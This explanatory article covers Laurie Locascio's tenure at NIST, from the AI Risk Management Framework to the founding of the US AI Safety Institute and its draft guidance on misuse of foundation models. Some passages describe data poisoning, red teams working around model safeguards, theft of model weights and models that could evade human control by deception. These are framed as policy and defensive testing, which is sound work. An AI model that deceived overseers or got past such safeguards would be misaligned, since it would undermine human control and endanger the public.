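# Laurie Locascio at NIST: the AI Risk Management Framework and the founding of the US AI Safety Institute

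## Locascio, NIST and the AI Risk Management Framework, 2022 to mid-2023

Laurie Locascio is an American bioengineer and analytical chemist who directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a laboratory agency of the US Department of Commerce, from April 2022 to the end of December 2024. During that time NIST published a general guide to managing the risks of AI systems, took on many duties under a presidential order on AI, and became the home of the US AI Safety Institute, a new body for testing advanced AI models. NIST is not a regulator, so any influence it had on AI depended on others choosing to use its guidance and measurements.

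Locascio worked at NIST for 31 years, according to the biography printed with her written testimony to Congress, *Examining NIST’s Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* (2024). She started there as a research biomedical engineer and rose to lead the Material Measurement Laboratory, which had about 1,000 research staff and $175 million a year. She also served as acting associate director for laboratory programs, the agency's second-ranking post. Her doctorate in toxicology was on shrinking biological tests. She left in late 2017 to become vice president for research at the University of Maryland and returned in April 2022 as NIST's 17th director. The biography mentions no research on AI, and nearly everything she later said about the subject reflects her career in measurement.

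### What NIST does, and what it cannot do

Measurement science is the study of how to measure a property so that different people get comparable and reliable results. A factory that swaps one sensor for another needs the same reading from both, and NIST makes this possible by tying instruments back to the true value of a unit such as the kilogram or the metre. NIST's staff also help to write documentary standards, the term Locascio used in her written testimony of May 2023, *An Overview of the Budget Proposal for the National Institute of Standards*, for written agreements among producers and users about how a product performs, what it works with or how safe it is. Private and international bodies develop these standards, with NIST as technical adviser and "honest broker". They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

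Congress founded NIST in 1901 to help American industry measure better, and did not give it the power to license AI products or punish the companies that make them. At a House hearing in May 2023, a congressman asked Locascio about a government sign-in service that had fallen short of NIST's digital identity guidelines. "We don't do the compliance piece," she answered, according to the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *An Overview of the Budget Proposal for the National Institute of Standards* (2024). She was talking about identity checks, but NIST also writes guidance for AI and leaves others to decide whether to enforce it.

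Congress called for the AI guidance in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The act's section on NIST, codified in the U.S. Code as *Standards for artificial intelligence* (2020), tells the agency to advance AI standards and guidelines, support a framework for reducing the risks of deploying AI, and support ways of testing training data and applications for bias. Congress, not Locascio, decided that the framework would be voluntary. *AI Risk Management Framework Is Among Emerging Federal Initiatives on AI* (2021), a law firm's newsletter, quotes the act's request for "a voluntary risk management framework", which was due within two years.

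NIST put out its first request for information on the project in late July 2021, about nine months before Locascio took office. Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, led the team that developed the framework, and NIST lists her as the author of the finished text (Tabassi, 2023). Locascio oversaw the final stage of the work, launched the framework and argued for it in public.

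### What the framework contains

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a document of some forty pages for anyone who designs, builds, buys or uses AI. It defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, good or bad. A rare error that kills somebody can therefore matter more than a common minor one. The framework gives no formula for combining probability and size.

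NIST treats AI risks separately from those of ordinary software because training data may become outdated or misrepresent the setting in which people use the system, failures of large pre-trained models are harder to predict, and testers often do not know what to test. It also calls AI systems "socio-technical", meaning that their risks come partly from the people and institutions around them, so a model that is harmless in one office can be dangerous in another.

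The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Locascio explained them at the launch on 26 January 2023 with a single example, a system for medical diagnosis. In the text of the speech that NIST published, she began with validity and reliability: the system has to deliver correct results and go on delivering them. NIST treats this as the base for all the rest, and its definition of validity refers to a specific intended use, so good results on one hospital's scans would not settle the matter for another hospital with different machines and patients. Next came safety, which in the example means no physical or psychological harm. Fairness means that the output must not favour one group of patients over others. (NIST adds in the framework that balanced predictions are not enough for fairness, since a system can treat groups evenly and still shut out people with disabilities.)

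For privacy, the developer in this example has to protect the health records used in training, and nobody should be able to infer a patient's personal information in some other way. The system should also be explainable and interpretable. Locascio stressed that the explanation has to suit its audience, because a physician, a technician and a patient need different accounts of the same diagnosis. NIST uses "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it did and what the output means for the person reading it. A secure and resilient system can withstand attacks and other unexpected events.

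Transparency and accountability came last. A misdiagnosed patient needs information about the system to get the diagnosis corrected. But Locascio warned that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, though it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is.

She then acknowledged that addressing the characteristics one at a time may not produce a trustworthy system, because "trade-offs are always involved". (The framework's wording is "usually".) She did not say which trade-offs a diagnostic system would face, but the framework describes some that could apply. The most accurate model may be the one that doctors can least interpret. Techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are sparse, which in turn affects fairness. A developer could therefore have to choose between privacy and accuracy for a rare disease with few patient records. NIST offers no rule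 for making that choice. It holds that analysis can show how large a trade-off is, but that how to settle it depends on the values at stake, and that whoever decides should do so openly and be able to justify the decision.

### Govern, map, measure, manage

The working part of the framework has four functions, which NIST divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, such as "roles are clear", and leaves the method to the organisation. A hospital deciding whether to buy Locascio's diagnostic system is a useful example.

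Under govern, the hospital lays the groundwork for everything else. It works out which laws apply, keeps an inventory of its AI systems, trains its staff, and writes down who is responsible for what. Its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk. It also plans for failures of the supplier's system and for retiring it safely.

The Map function establishes the system's context. The hospital documents what the system is for, who will use it and on which patients, its known limits, and how doctors will oversee it. It estimates the likelihood and size of each benefit and harm, using past incidents and the views of both staff and outsiders. It also sets its risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will accept to get the benefits. The hospital should then know enough to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

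Under the measure function, the hospital chooses metrics, beginning with the most serious risks, and tests the system in conditions close to those on its own wards. People who did not build the system take part in the assessment. The hospital checks each of the seven characteristics and records any risk that it cannot measure. It keeps monitoring the system after it goes into use, and gives patients and staff a way to report problems and appeal against results.

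In the Manage function, the hospital acts on what it has found. It decides whether the system does its job and whether to proceed, compares it with alternatives that do not use AI, and ranks the remaining risks. The hospital can reduce a risk, pass it to someone else, avoid it or accept it. It needs a way to switch the system off, a recovery plan, and a routine for telling the people affected when something goes wrong.

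NIST says organisations can choose among the framework's subcategories and take its functions in almost any order, rather than treat it as a checklist. It expects most to start with govern and then map. A companion playbook lists concrete actions they can take. Organisations can also write a profile, a version of the framework for one use or technology. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as examples.

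### How NIST made it

Locascio said at the launch that NIST had heard from more than 240 organisations in industry, universities, civil society and government. They answered the request for information, attended three workshops, and commented on a concept paper and then two drafts. There were also public forums and many small meetings. The White House science office gave extensive input too. Its deputy director, Alondra Nelson, credited NIST in her launch remarks with seeking out communities that "have long been an afterthought".

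Both parties in Congress liked the process. The Republican chairman of the House science committee, Frank Lucas, praised it as transparent and bottom-up. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, pointed out that NIST had done the work with "limited resources and only a handful of staff" (Lofgren, 2023, *An Overview of the Budget Proposal for the National Institute of Standards*).

Wide consultation makes a text more usable and acceptable, but it does not show that the text works. On launch day, Graves (2023), in *Remarks by Hon. Don Graves, Deputy Secretary, US Department of Commerce*, said the framework's true value would depend on whether people used it and whether it changed "processes and culture". He asked how readily small companies could apply it and whether it would lead to more trustworthy AI. NIST had no answer yet, but it promised to develop ways to evaluate the framework's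 effectiveness. It expects to hold a formal review no later than 2028.

### From measurement to trust to adoption

Locascio's case for the framework starts with measurement, her former field. At the launch, she said NIST had made the framework measurable because "if you cannot measure something, you cannot improve it". She said organisations that measure and manage their risks would build more trustworthy systems, which would win the public's trust, and that this trust would drive innovation. She did not explain the link between trust and innovation in that speech. In her testimony of May 2024, she argued that people do not adopt technologies they do not trust, and that a country that fails to adopt a technology loses both its benefits and the chance to lead in it.

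Measurement, the first step, is reliable in the fields where Locascio made her career, because a kilogram is the same in every laboratory. AI has no comparable standard. In the framework, NIST acknowledges that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure risk or trustworthiness, that organisations can game or oversimplify their metrics, and that laboratory results may not hold in the real world. It also warns that a risk nobody can measure is not necessarily small. So in 2023 the maxim about measuring and improving was more a research programme than a description of what anyone could already do.

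The step from trustworthiness to trust is weaker. People can trust an untrustworthy system, and NIST notes that they often see AI as more objective than humans and may assume it works well everywhere. Better measurement might therefore lower trust in some systems, which would be a good outcome but not the one in the argument.

People did not wait to trust AI before using it, either. At the May 2023 hearing, a congressman asked Locascio how accurate ChatGPT's answers were. She replied that she could not speak to that, and the public was using it anyway. The argument that adoption depends on trust seems most convincing for buyers with a lot to lose. A hospital wants evidence before it uses a system in patient care, and a shared way of producing that evidence could well speed the purchase. Trust seems much less necessary for people to start using a free chatbot.

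### A framework without force or thresholds

Companies are free to ignore the framework, and Nextgov's *NIST Debuts Long-Anticipated AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) reported that adopting it brought neither penalties nor rewards. Lofgren, who supported the work, worried that with AI moving so fast "voluntary guardrails will be too little too late". NIST partly concedes this in the framework, writing that using it will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives.

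Part of NIST's reply is that Congress asked it only for voluntary guidance. NIST also wrote the framework to fit alongside whatever laws apply, so a legislature, regulator or customer can impose requirements that NIST cannot. In testimony to Congress, NIST called the framework "exceptionally well-received" and said that public and private bodies in the US and abroad were adopting it or building it into their practices.

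That last claim was hard to check in 2023. Locascio said at the May hearing that industry had already adopted the framework. Later that morning Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked whether federal agencies had, and she said she did not know how far either agencies or industry had adopted it. Both answers may be true, if some companies had adopted it and nobody had counted them, but neither shows that processes and culture had changed, which was Graves's test.

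A different complaint is that the framework sets no numerical limits on risk. It gives no maximum error rate for a diagnostic system and no level of danger above which a developer must stop. NIST says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because acceptable risk depends on how a system is used and shifts as systems and social norms change. An error rate that is acceptable in a film recommender, for example, would be too high for a cancer test. NIST asks organisations to follow any limits already set by law or by their industry, and otherwise to define a reasonable tolerance of their own.

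This is a good reason for a document that has to cover every sector. The drawback is that two hospitals could carry out all 72 subcategories on the same diagnostic system, one could buy it and the other refuse, and both would still be following the framework. NIST comes closest to a hard limit in a passage on unacceptable risk, where it says that if severe harm is occurring or imminent, or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the danger. But the organisation judges for itself whether it has reached that point. NIST also acknowledges that, while disputes over risk tolerance remain unresolved, this sort of framework may not yet be much use in some settings.

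### The May 2023 hearing and generative AI

Locascio appeared before the House science committee on 10 May 2023 to defend the administration's 2024 budget request of about $1.6 billion for NIST, including $995 million for research. According to her written testimony, AI would get a $5 million increase for a collaborative research institute, more technical staff, and testbeds on which NIST and industry could evaluate AI systems. Quantum science, biotechnology and advanced communications would each get the same. Cybersecurity would get $20 million.

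Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, asked what message the small sum for AI sent, given the alarm in the industry at the time. Locascio did not defend the amount, but said NIST would focus the money tightly on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, by applying the framework to its particular risks. Lieu reminded her that OpenAI had released GPT-4 two months after the framework came out, and asked when a new framework would appear. She told him that NIST would apply the existing framework rather than write a separate one.

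Members also pressed Locascio on how the framework fitted with the White House's own work on AI. Lucas saw discrepancies between it and the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which sets out protections the public should have against automated systems. Locascio answered that NIST had published a comparison showing the two to be compatible, and that NIST's document was the one about measurement and standards. Lieu asked why the White House budget office was drafting its own AI guidance for federal agencies when NIST had just spent so long on a framework. Locascio said she could not speak for that office, but that it had asked for NIST's input.

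She used her sharpest language about China. Asked about the danger of Chinese leadership in AI standards, she called the question of who writes them "truly existential" and said the United States and its partners should ensure that global standards reflected their values and not those of autocracies. This argument differs from the one about measurement. The idea that standards carry political values is hard to reconcile with the view of NIST as a neutral technical adviser, and no one at the hearing asked her to do so.

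The promised work on generative AI began six weeks later. On 22 June Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a public working group of volunteer experts, which NIST would run online. In NIST's announcement, Locascio called the group "especially timely" given the speed and scale of the technology, and said NIST wanted tools to understand and manage the risks better. The group's first task was to gather advice for a generative AI profile of the framework. It would then support NIST's work on testing, including NIST's part in a public AI event at that year's DEF CON hacking conference. In the longer run, it would look at uses of generative AI in health, the environment and climate. Volunteers had until 9 July to sign up and could choose to help draft the profile, which NIST finished in 2024.

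## The executive order, the new institute and the shortage of money, October 2023 to May 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024), the order gave more than 100 tasks to over 50 federal bodies. NIST, which had spent the year promoting a voluntary framework, now had deadlines set by the president. In a NIST statement published the same day, Locascio committed the agency to producing "meaningful evaluation guidelines, testing environments, and information resources" for organisations that build or use AI.

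### NIST's tasks and deadlines

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) assigned most of NIST's tasks to the Secretary of Commerce, "acting through the Director" of NIST. Raimondo was therefore accountable for the results, while Locascio's agency did the work. The order assigned the tasks on AI-generated content and international standards to the secretary without mentioning NIST, but NIST took them on too. The dates below are calculated from the number of days the order allowed, except for the last two, which are NIST's own because those deadlines depended on when it delivered earlier documents.

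| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 27 April 2024 | Start working with industry on how sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA should screen orders |
| 26 June 2024 | Report to the White House on ways to authenticate, label and detect AI-generated content |
| 26 July 2024 | Write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI |
| 26 July 2024 | Write a companion to NIST's guide to secure software development, covering generative AI and the most powerful models |
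| 26 July 2024 | Launch an initiative on benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities, especially harmful ones |
| 26 July 2024 | Write guidelines for red-teaming and help to provide testbeds |
| 26 July 2024 | Plan how to promote AI standards internationally |
| 29 October 2024 | Write guidelines for judging differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what shared data can reveal about any one person |
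| 24 December 2024 | Issue guidance on authenticating and detecting content |
| 26 January 2025 | Report to the president on the international standards plan |

In *AI Innovation Lab*, a slide presentation from June, Tabassi (2024) gave the same dates except for the DNA work. Biden had allowed only 180 days for it, but she listed it among the later tasks, and her earliest deadline was 26 June. The work was supposed to draw on a White House framework that was also due at 180 days, which may explain the later date. She left out the smaller duties of giving federal agencies tools for following new rules on AI risk and contributing to a State Department handbook on AI in global development.

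Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. Biden wanted it especially for "dual-use foundation models", which are general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and could seriously threaten security. The order's examples are models that make it much easier for non-experts to produce biological or chemical weapons, that automate powerful cyberattacks, or that evade human control by deception.

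The order gave NIST's guidance some of the force that the framework lacked, without making NIST a regulator, because other parts of government would impose the requirements. Biden told Commerce to make the developers of dual-use models report their security measures and the results of red-team tests based on NIST's guidance. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the rule applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. No test result would by itself stop a release. Biden also told the Department of Homeland Security to work the AI RMF into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and told White House officials to take steps towards making parts of those guidelines mandatory. Federal agencies would face minimum requirements drawn partly from the framework.

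The order provided no money. A president cannot appropriate funds, and its closing provisions make the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations".

### A new institute inside NIST

The order does not mention an AI safety institute. Vice President Kamala Harris and Raimondo announced one on 1 November, two days after Biden signed the order, while both were in Britain during an international summit on AI safety. Commerce later said Biden had directed the institute's creation to support the department's work under the order. Locascio was "thrilled that NIST is taking on this critical role", according to MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute*. She presented the institute as an extension of NIST's existing AI work that would draw on talent from inside and outside the agency.

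NIST could not staff such a body quickly, so it looked for partners. On 2 November it invited organisations with relevant technical skills to join a consortium, and gave them a month to send letters of interest. Raimondo announced the consortium, with more than 200 members, in February 2024 in the Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*. By June there were more than 280 members, from industry, universities and civil society. Their five working groups covered generative AI risk, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security, which closely matched NIST's tasks under the order. The consortium gave a small agency access to expertise it could not have hired. But AI companies were now helping to write the guidance that others would use to test their models, so NIST's reputation for impartiality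 mattered more.

Raimondo also chose the institute's leaders. In the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, she named Elizabeth Kelly as director and Tabassi, who had led the work on the framework, as chief technology officer. Kelly was a lawyer and White House economic adviser who had helped design the executive order. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, described Kelly as setting up the institute "under Secretary Raimondo's leadership". Locascio contributed a sentence of support to the announcement, saying she was confident that the two would develop "the measurement science needed to promote safe and trustworthy development of AI".

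Raimondo added five more people in April, according to the Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of the most advanced models for "capabilities of national security concern". He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems in line with human interests, and had earlier worked at OpenAI on training language models from human feedback. Adam Russell, from the University of Southern California, became chief vision officer, and Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, became senior adviser for civil society. Mara Campbell, a Commerce official, ran operations. Mark Latonero, who had worked on the AI RMF at NIST before moving to the White House, led international work.

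Locascio again welcomed the appointments and repeated that they would help establish measurement science. Commerce did not describe any part she had played in choosing the team. The institute was inside NIST and relied on NIST's reputation, but the secretary picked the people who would run it, several of them from outside the agency.

### The letter of December 2023

NIST faced objections from members of Congress over the institute before the institute had a director. On 14 December 2023 six members of the House science committee, three from each party, wrote to Locascio about plans to pay outside groups for research on AI safety. Lucas and Lofgren, who had both praised NIST's work on the framework, led the group. In the letter they also praised the agency's work on AI, but they distrusted the field whose research it was about to fund.

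The lawmakers wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not been improved in response to expert criticism, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding*. They also complained of "significant disagreement" over the field's scope and definitions, and wrote that some outside groups "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". They wanted NIST to hold its grant recipients to the standards of other federally funded science, and asked for a briefing on how it would award the money.

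The news report *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, published that month, gives the fullest account of what led to the letter. Heather Vaughan, a spokeswoman for Lucas, told the reporter that NIST staff had said at a committee briefing on 2 November that NIST intended to make research grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention these plans at a public session on the institute on 17 November, or when it briefed congressional staff on 11 December.

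The lawmakers did not name the two groups. Two anonymous people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, told the reporter that one was the RAND Corporation, a think tank. RAND's senior staff had advised extensively on the executive order. RAND had also received more than $15 million that year from the foundation Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy funds causes linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Critics of the movement think it gives too much weight to catastrophic risks from AI, for which they see little evidence, and too little to existing harms.

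NIST answered that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and that "no determinations have been made". Its spokesperson would not say whether staff had told the committee about a partnership with RAND. NIST also promised to carry out its duties under the order openly. Five days after the letter, it published a request for information on red-teaming, generative AI and its other new tasks, and took public comments until early February. It is not clear whether the letter prompted the request.

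The complaint about process was well supported. A named official gave dates for what NIST had disclosed and when it had kept quiet, and NIST did not publicly contradict her. NIST said it had decided nothing, which is compatible with her account because an agency can have a plan before it makes a decision. But no money had gone out, so the lawmakers had found a lack of openness about a plan and no improperly awarded grant.

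The claims about research quality are harder to assess. The lawmakers were right about definitions, since NIST had acknowledged in the framework that there was no consensus on how to measure AI risk. But that is as much a reason to fund research as to be wary of it, and it applies to research on bias in hiring software as well as research on catastrophes. To support their doubts about quality, the lawmakers cited in a footnote a recent RAND report on AI and biosecurity that had not gone through academic peer review. That is a fair concern when a government agency may rely on the findings, but it does not show that the report was wrong, and a single report cannot support a claim about what AI safety researchers "often" do.

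RAND's role remains likely but unconfirmed. The footnote fits what the two anonymous people said, but RAND did not answer the reporter's questions, and Vaughan would neither confirm nor deny the name. One of the anonymous people worked for a large technology company, which might have reasons to dislike RAND's influence on AI policy.

### Less money for more work

Congress passed the 2024 budget late in the financial year and cut NIST's funding. Lofgren put the cut to NIST's programmes at 10%. In written answers to questions for Locascio, NIST put the cut to its research account at $33 million, excluding outside projects that Congress had ordered it to fund. That is only about 3% of the $975 million the administration requested for the account the following year, so Lofgren's figure presumably describes a broader total.

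Because the budget came late, NIST could cut only spending it had not yet committed to, such as grants, contracts and travel. It planned to take $12.3 million of the $33 million from grants and similar awards. A forensic science centre led by Iowa State University lost the last year of a ten-year award, worth $3.8 million. Taylor (2024) reported in *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* that NIST also stopped hiring and reduced its numbers of students and postdoctoral researchers.

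At the same time, the agency had to deal with a backlog of thousands of entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the government's catalogue of known software flaws. NIST moved up to $8.5 million a year into the database from its already reduced research budget. To pay for this, it cut back work on government identity cards. It also sent fewer people to some standards meetings, even though it was supposed to be planning a worldwide effort on AI standards.

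Members of both parties tried to get the institute money of its own. Four senators asked for $10 million in the 2024 budget, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). A group of House members made the same request in February, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Lofgren signed both this request and the December letter, so they evidently objected to how NIST was planning its grants, not to the institute itself. By May NIST was spending $6 million on the institute, according to Locascio in FedScoop's *NIST would 'have to consider' workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through* (2024).

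The administration requested much more for 2025, a total of $50 million for AI. NIST described this as an increase of $41.7 million, which implies that it already had about $8.3 million for such work. The institute would receive $40.1 million of the total, and NIST's laboratories the other $9.9 million for basic research on understanding and testing AI. When Lucas asked Locascio in writing to justify a "$50 million price tag" for the institute, he was therefore including the laboratories' share.

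Even so, the institute would have had nearly seven times what NIST was spending on it in May. NIST argued that the government needed to recruit experts at a time when companies and foreign governments were investing billions in AI. The institute planned to pilot pre-deployment testing (evaluating a model before its developer releases it), and the extra money would turn the pilot into "a reliable apparatus".

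The AI request also had to compete for money with repairs to NIST's buildings. In her testimony of May 2024, Locascio cited a National Academies finding that about 63% of the agency's research facilities failed to meet federal standards for acceptable condition. Leaking roofs had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars. A laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, had to work around power failures and surges that damaged its equipment, and a radiation calibration service in Maryland had closed because NIST could not control conditions in its building.

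Lucas cited the Academies' estimate that NIST would have to spend $420 million to $550 million a year for 12 years to fix this. The administration asked for $311.5 million for 2025, so even full funding would have left the agency more than $100 million short of the lower figure. Testing a language model costs far less than rebuilding a radiation laboratory, but both requests went to the same appropriators.

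### The hearing of 22 May 2024

Locascio defended the request before the House science committee on 22 May. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas*, Lucas (2024) was pleased that the White House had recognised NIST's expertise, but he called the agency's resources "spread exceptionally thin" and worried that the new duties would take attention away from "core NIST programs". He also thought the deadlines were short and, repeating a phrase from the December letter, said the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right".

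His worry about core work had some basis. NIST said in its written answers that, in choosing what to cut, it had tried to protect the areas Congress had marked as priorities. These included critical and emerging technologies, such as AI, which left other work, such as forensics, more exposed. But although AI was competing with the rest of NIST for money, it had not caused the shortage. Congress had set both the priorities and the budget, and the $6 million for the institute was small next to a $33 million cut.

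Lofgren asked what would happen if Congress accepted a further 6% cut proposed by House Republicans. Locascio had so far avoided reducing the workforce but would not rule it out. "We will have to consider that," she said. She told the committee that the 2024 cuts had already halted momentum in several areas, including new standards for electric vehicles and for clinical and biological measurement.

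She was much more confident about the executive order, telling Lucas that NIST was "on target to meet all" of its deadlines. She cited recent publications on AI-generated content, a draft plan for international standards, and the institute's vision paper, published the day before. Her assurance was a forecast, since most of the deadlines were at least two months away and the main documents NIST had published in April were drafts for public comment.

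Suzanne Bonamici and Gabe Amo, both Democrats, asked how far NIST would have to scale back the institute if its funding stayed low. Locascio replied that it would be "very, very tough" to continue writing guidelines, evaluating models and doing research without more money. NIST could still be on target with the order because most of its tasks were documents that a small staff could finish once, whereas testing has to be repeated for each new generation of models.

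Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who had signed the December letter, asked whether the institute would pay too much attention to existential threats and too little to the "concrete tangible harms confronting us right now". Locascio answered that it would concentrate on "safety science", work with other countries and test large language models, and promised that all its work would be science based. This did not settle which harms an institute with $6 million should study first, because both kinds can be studied scientifically. Raimondo's department had given a clearer indication of its priorities in April, when it hired Christiano to test for dangers to national security.

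## Guidance, model testing and international work, April to December 2024

Raimondo released the AI Safety Institute's strategic vision on 21 May 2024, the day before Locascio's hearing and the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the vision rested on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. The institute's goals were to advance that science, spread good practice, and support other organisations working on AI safety. Like the AI RMF, it started without standard metrics for the most advanced models or well-developed ways of testing them.

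Kelly put the reasoning more briefly in June, in slides she presented alongside Tabassi's: "Safety breeds trust, trust provides confidence in adoption, and adoption accelerates innovation." This is close to Locascio's argument at the launch of the framework, but it replaces measurement with safety, which is less closely linked to trust. A hospital gains confidence in a diagnostic model by seeing it work on patients like its own. Kelly's testers planned to look first for capabilities that could threaten national security, and the hospital would learn nothing about its diagnoses from a finding that a model gives little help with nerve agents. A better reason for such tests, which does not depend on trust, is that misuse could hurt people who never chose to adopt the technology.

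Lucas later asked in writing why the vision had not come sooner. In the written answers to questions for Locascio, NIST replied that the vision came about three months after Kelly's appointment on 7 February, and that the institute had needed the time to build a team, consult widely and revise its drafts. This explains the delay in the spring but not the three months before February, when the institute had no director. Appointing one was up to Raimondo. More than 200 organisations had joined the consortium before they could read what the institute intended to do.

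### The July documents

On 26 July, 270 days after Biden signed the order, the Department of Commerce announced three finished documents, one draft and testing software. Locascio and Raimondo both made statements about the release. Locascio said generative AI brings risks "significantly different from those we see with traditional software", and that the documents would help software creators reduce them while supporting innovation.

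NIST's generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), or AI 600-1, helps organisations that use the AI RMF apply it to systems that produce text, images or code. It describes 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions, sorted under govern, map, measure and manage. One risk is confabulation, NIST's word for false content that a model presents with confidence. Language models predict the next word from statistical patterns in their training data, which often produces true sentences but sometimes false ones. Other risks include leaks of personal data, sexual images made without consent, the environmental cost of training, and people relying too heavily on a chatbot or becoming emotionally attached to it. NIST also warns about many organisations using the same model. If most employers screened applicants with one system, a single flaw could lead them all to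 reject the same people.

NIST included only risks for which it saw existing evidence, and left out speculative ones from more advanced future systems. For example, it listed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the 12 risks, but reported that in recent studies language models had given would-be biological attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine offers. It was more concerned about specialised biological design tools, and recommended continued monitoring of both. This gave readers a fair picture of the models of early 2024, but a document built this way goes out of date as models improve, unless NIST keeps revising it.

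The advice is also narrower than the list of risks. Most of the suggested actions concern governance, the origin of content, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure, because NIST's volunteer working group had concentrated on those four subjects.

In a companion to its guide on secure software, NIST asks developers to check their training data for tampering, bias and poisoning. An attacker poisons data by adding bad examples, which might teach a car's vision system to read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The free testing software, Dioptra, lets users choose attacks on a model and measure how much the model's performance falls. The Commerce Department suggested that government agencies and smaller businesses could use Dioptra to check developers' claims. The law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *NIST Issues New AI Risk Mitigation Guidelines and Software* (2024) that following the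 guidance and using the software were voluntary.

### The draft on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote the draft released that day, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2024), though Locascio's name is on the title page as director of NIST. The draft is mainly for the companies that first build powerful general-purpose models. It covers only deliberate misuse, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and sexual images of children, and leaves bias, hallucination and accidents to other guidance.

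The work begins before training, when the developer writes a list of threat profiles, each naming a kind of attacker, a harmful task, and the capabilities that would help with it. The developer estimates the new model's capabilities by comparing it with existing models, and sets a threshold of unacceptable risk for each profile. It also has to consider theft, because a thief can run a stolen model without the company's monitoring. The institute recommends combining the model's expected dangerous capabilities with the probability of theft, and changing or halting development until the risk is within the threshold.

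After training, the developer measures what the model can do. It can start with cheap tests, since a model that fails an easy version of a dangerous task will probably fail the real one. If the model passes, the developer needs more expensive tests, because success on a simple benchmark may not carry over to realistic conditions. Independent red teams then try to get around the safeguards, and the developer has to allow for attackers with more time or expertise than those teams had. The developer should release the model only if the remaining risk is within its own tolerance, preferably with a margin of safety. After release, it should watch for misuse, promise not to sue researchers who look for flaws in good faith, pay them for what they find, and publish regular reports.

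This is much more specific than the AI RMF and tells companies to be ready to stop. But each company still chooses its own limits, as with the AI RMF.

The methods were immature too, as the institute acknowledged. SIIA, a software industry association, asked it to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) supported the draft overall but noted that it asked developers to describe their evaluations in enough detail for others to reproduce them without specifying which details to include. Only three of 14 major developers were running evaluations for intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. In one study, changing only the format of the prompts changed a language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, so a company could follow the draft in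 good faith, omit a detail like this, and publish a result that nobody could check.

### The argument over open weights

The sharpest criticism was about open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and alter it. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, complained in *Comment on NIST/AISI AI 800-1* (2024) that the institute had treated open-source AI as an "inconvenient afterthought". Of the 14 example safeguards in the draft's appendix, he judged nine incompatible with open release and read another as a warning against it. The other four concerned training, so any developer could use them. He also argued that the draft's objective of preventing theft made no sense for a developer who gives the weights away.

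The think tank TechFreedom's *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models* also criticised the draft as inconsistent with a recent report on open models by another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. That agency had judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what attackers could already do with other tools. TechFreedom wanted NIST to do the same and to consider the benefits of openness. Mozilla (2024) and the AI Alliance, a coalition that favours open development, also asked for guidance that would work for more than a few companies with closed models.

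TechFreedom overstated parts of its criticism. The institute had limited its objective on theft to cases "where doing so is necessary to manage misuse risk", so publishing a model's weights did not automatically violate that objective. It had also told developers to compare the help a model gives an attacker with the help available from other models and digital tools, which is a way of assessing marginal risk. But TechFreedom was right that the draft omitted the particular benefits of open models.

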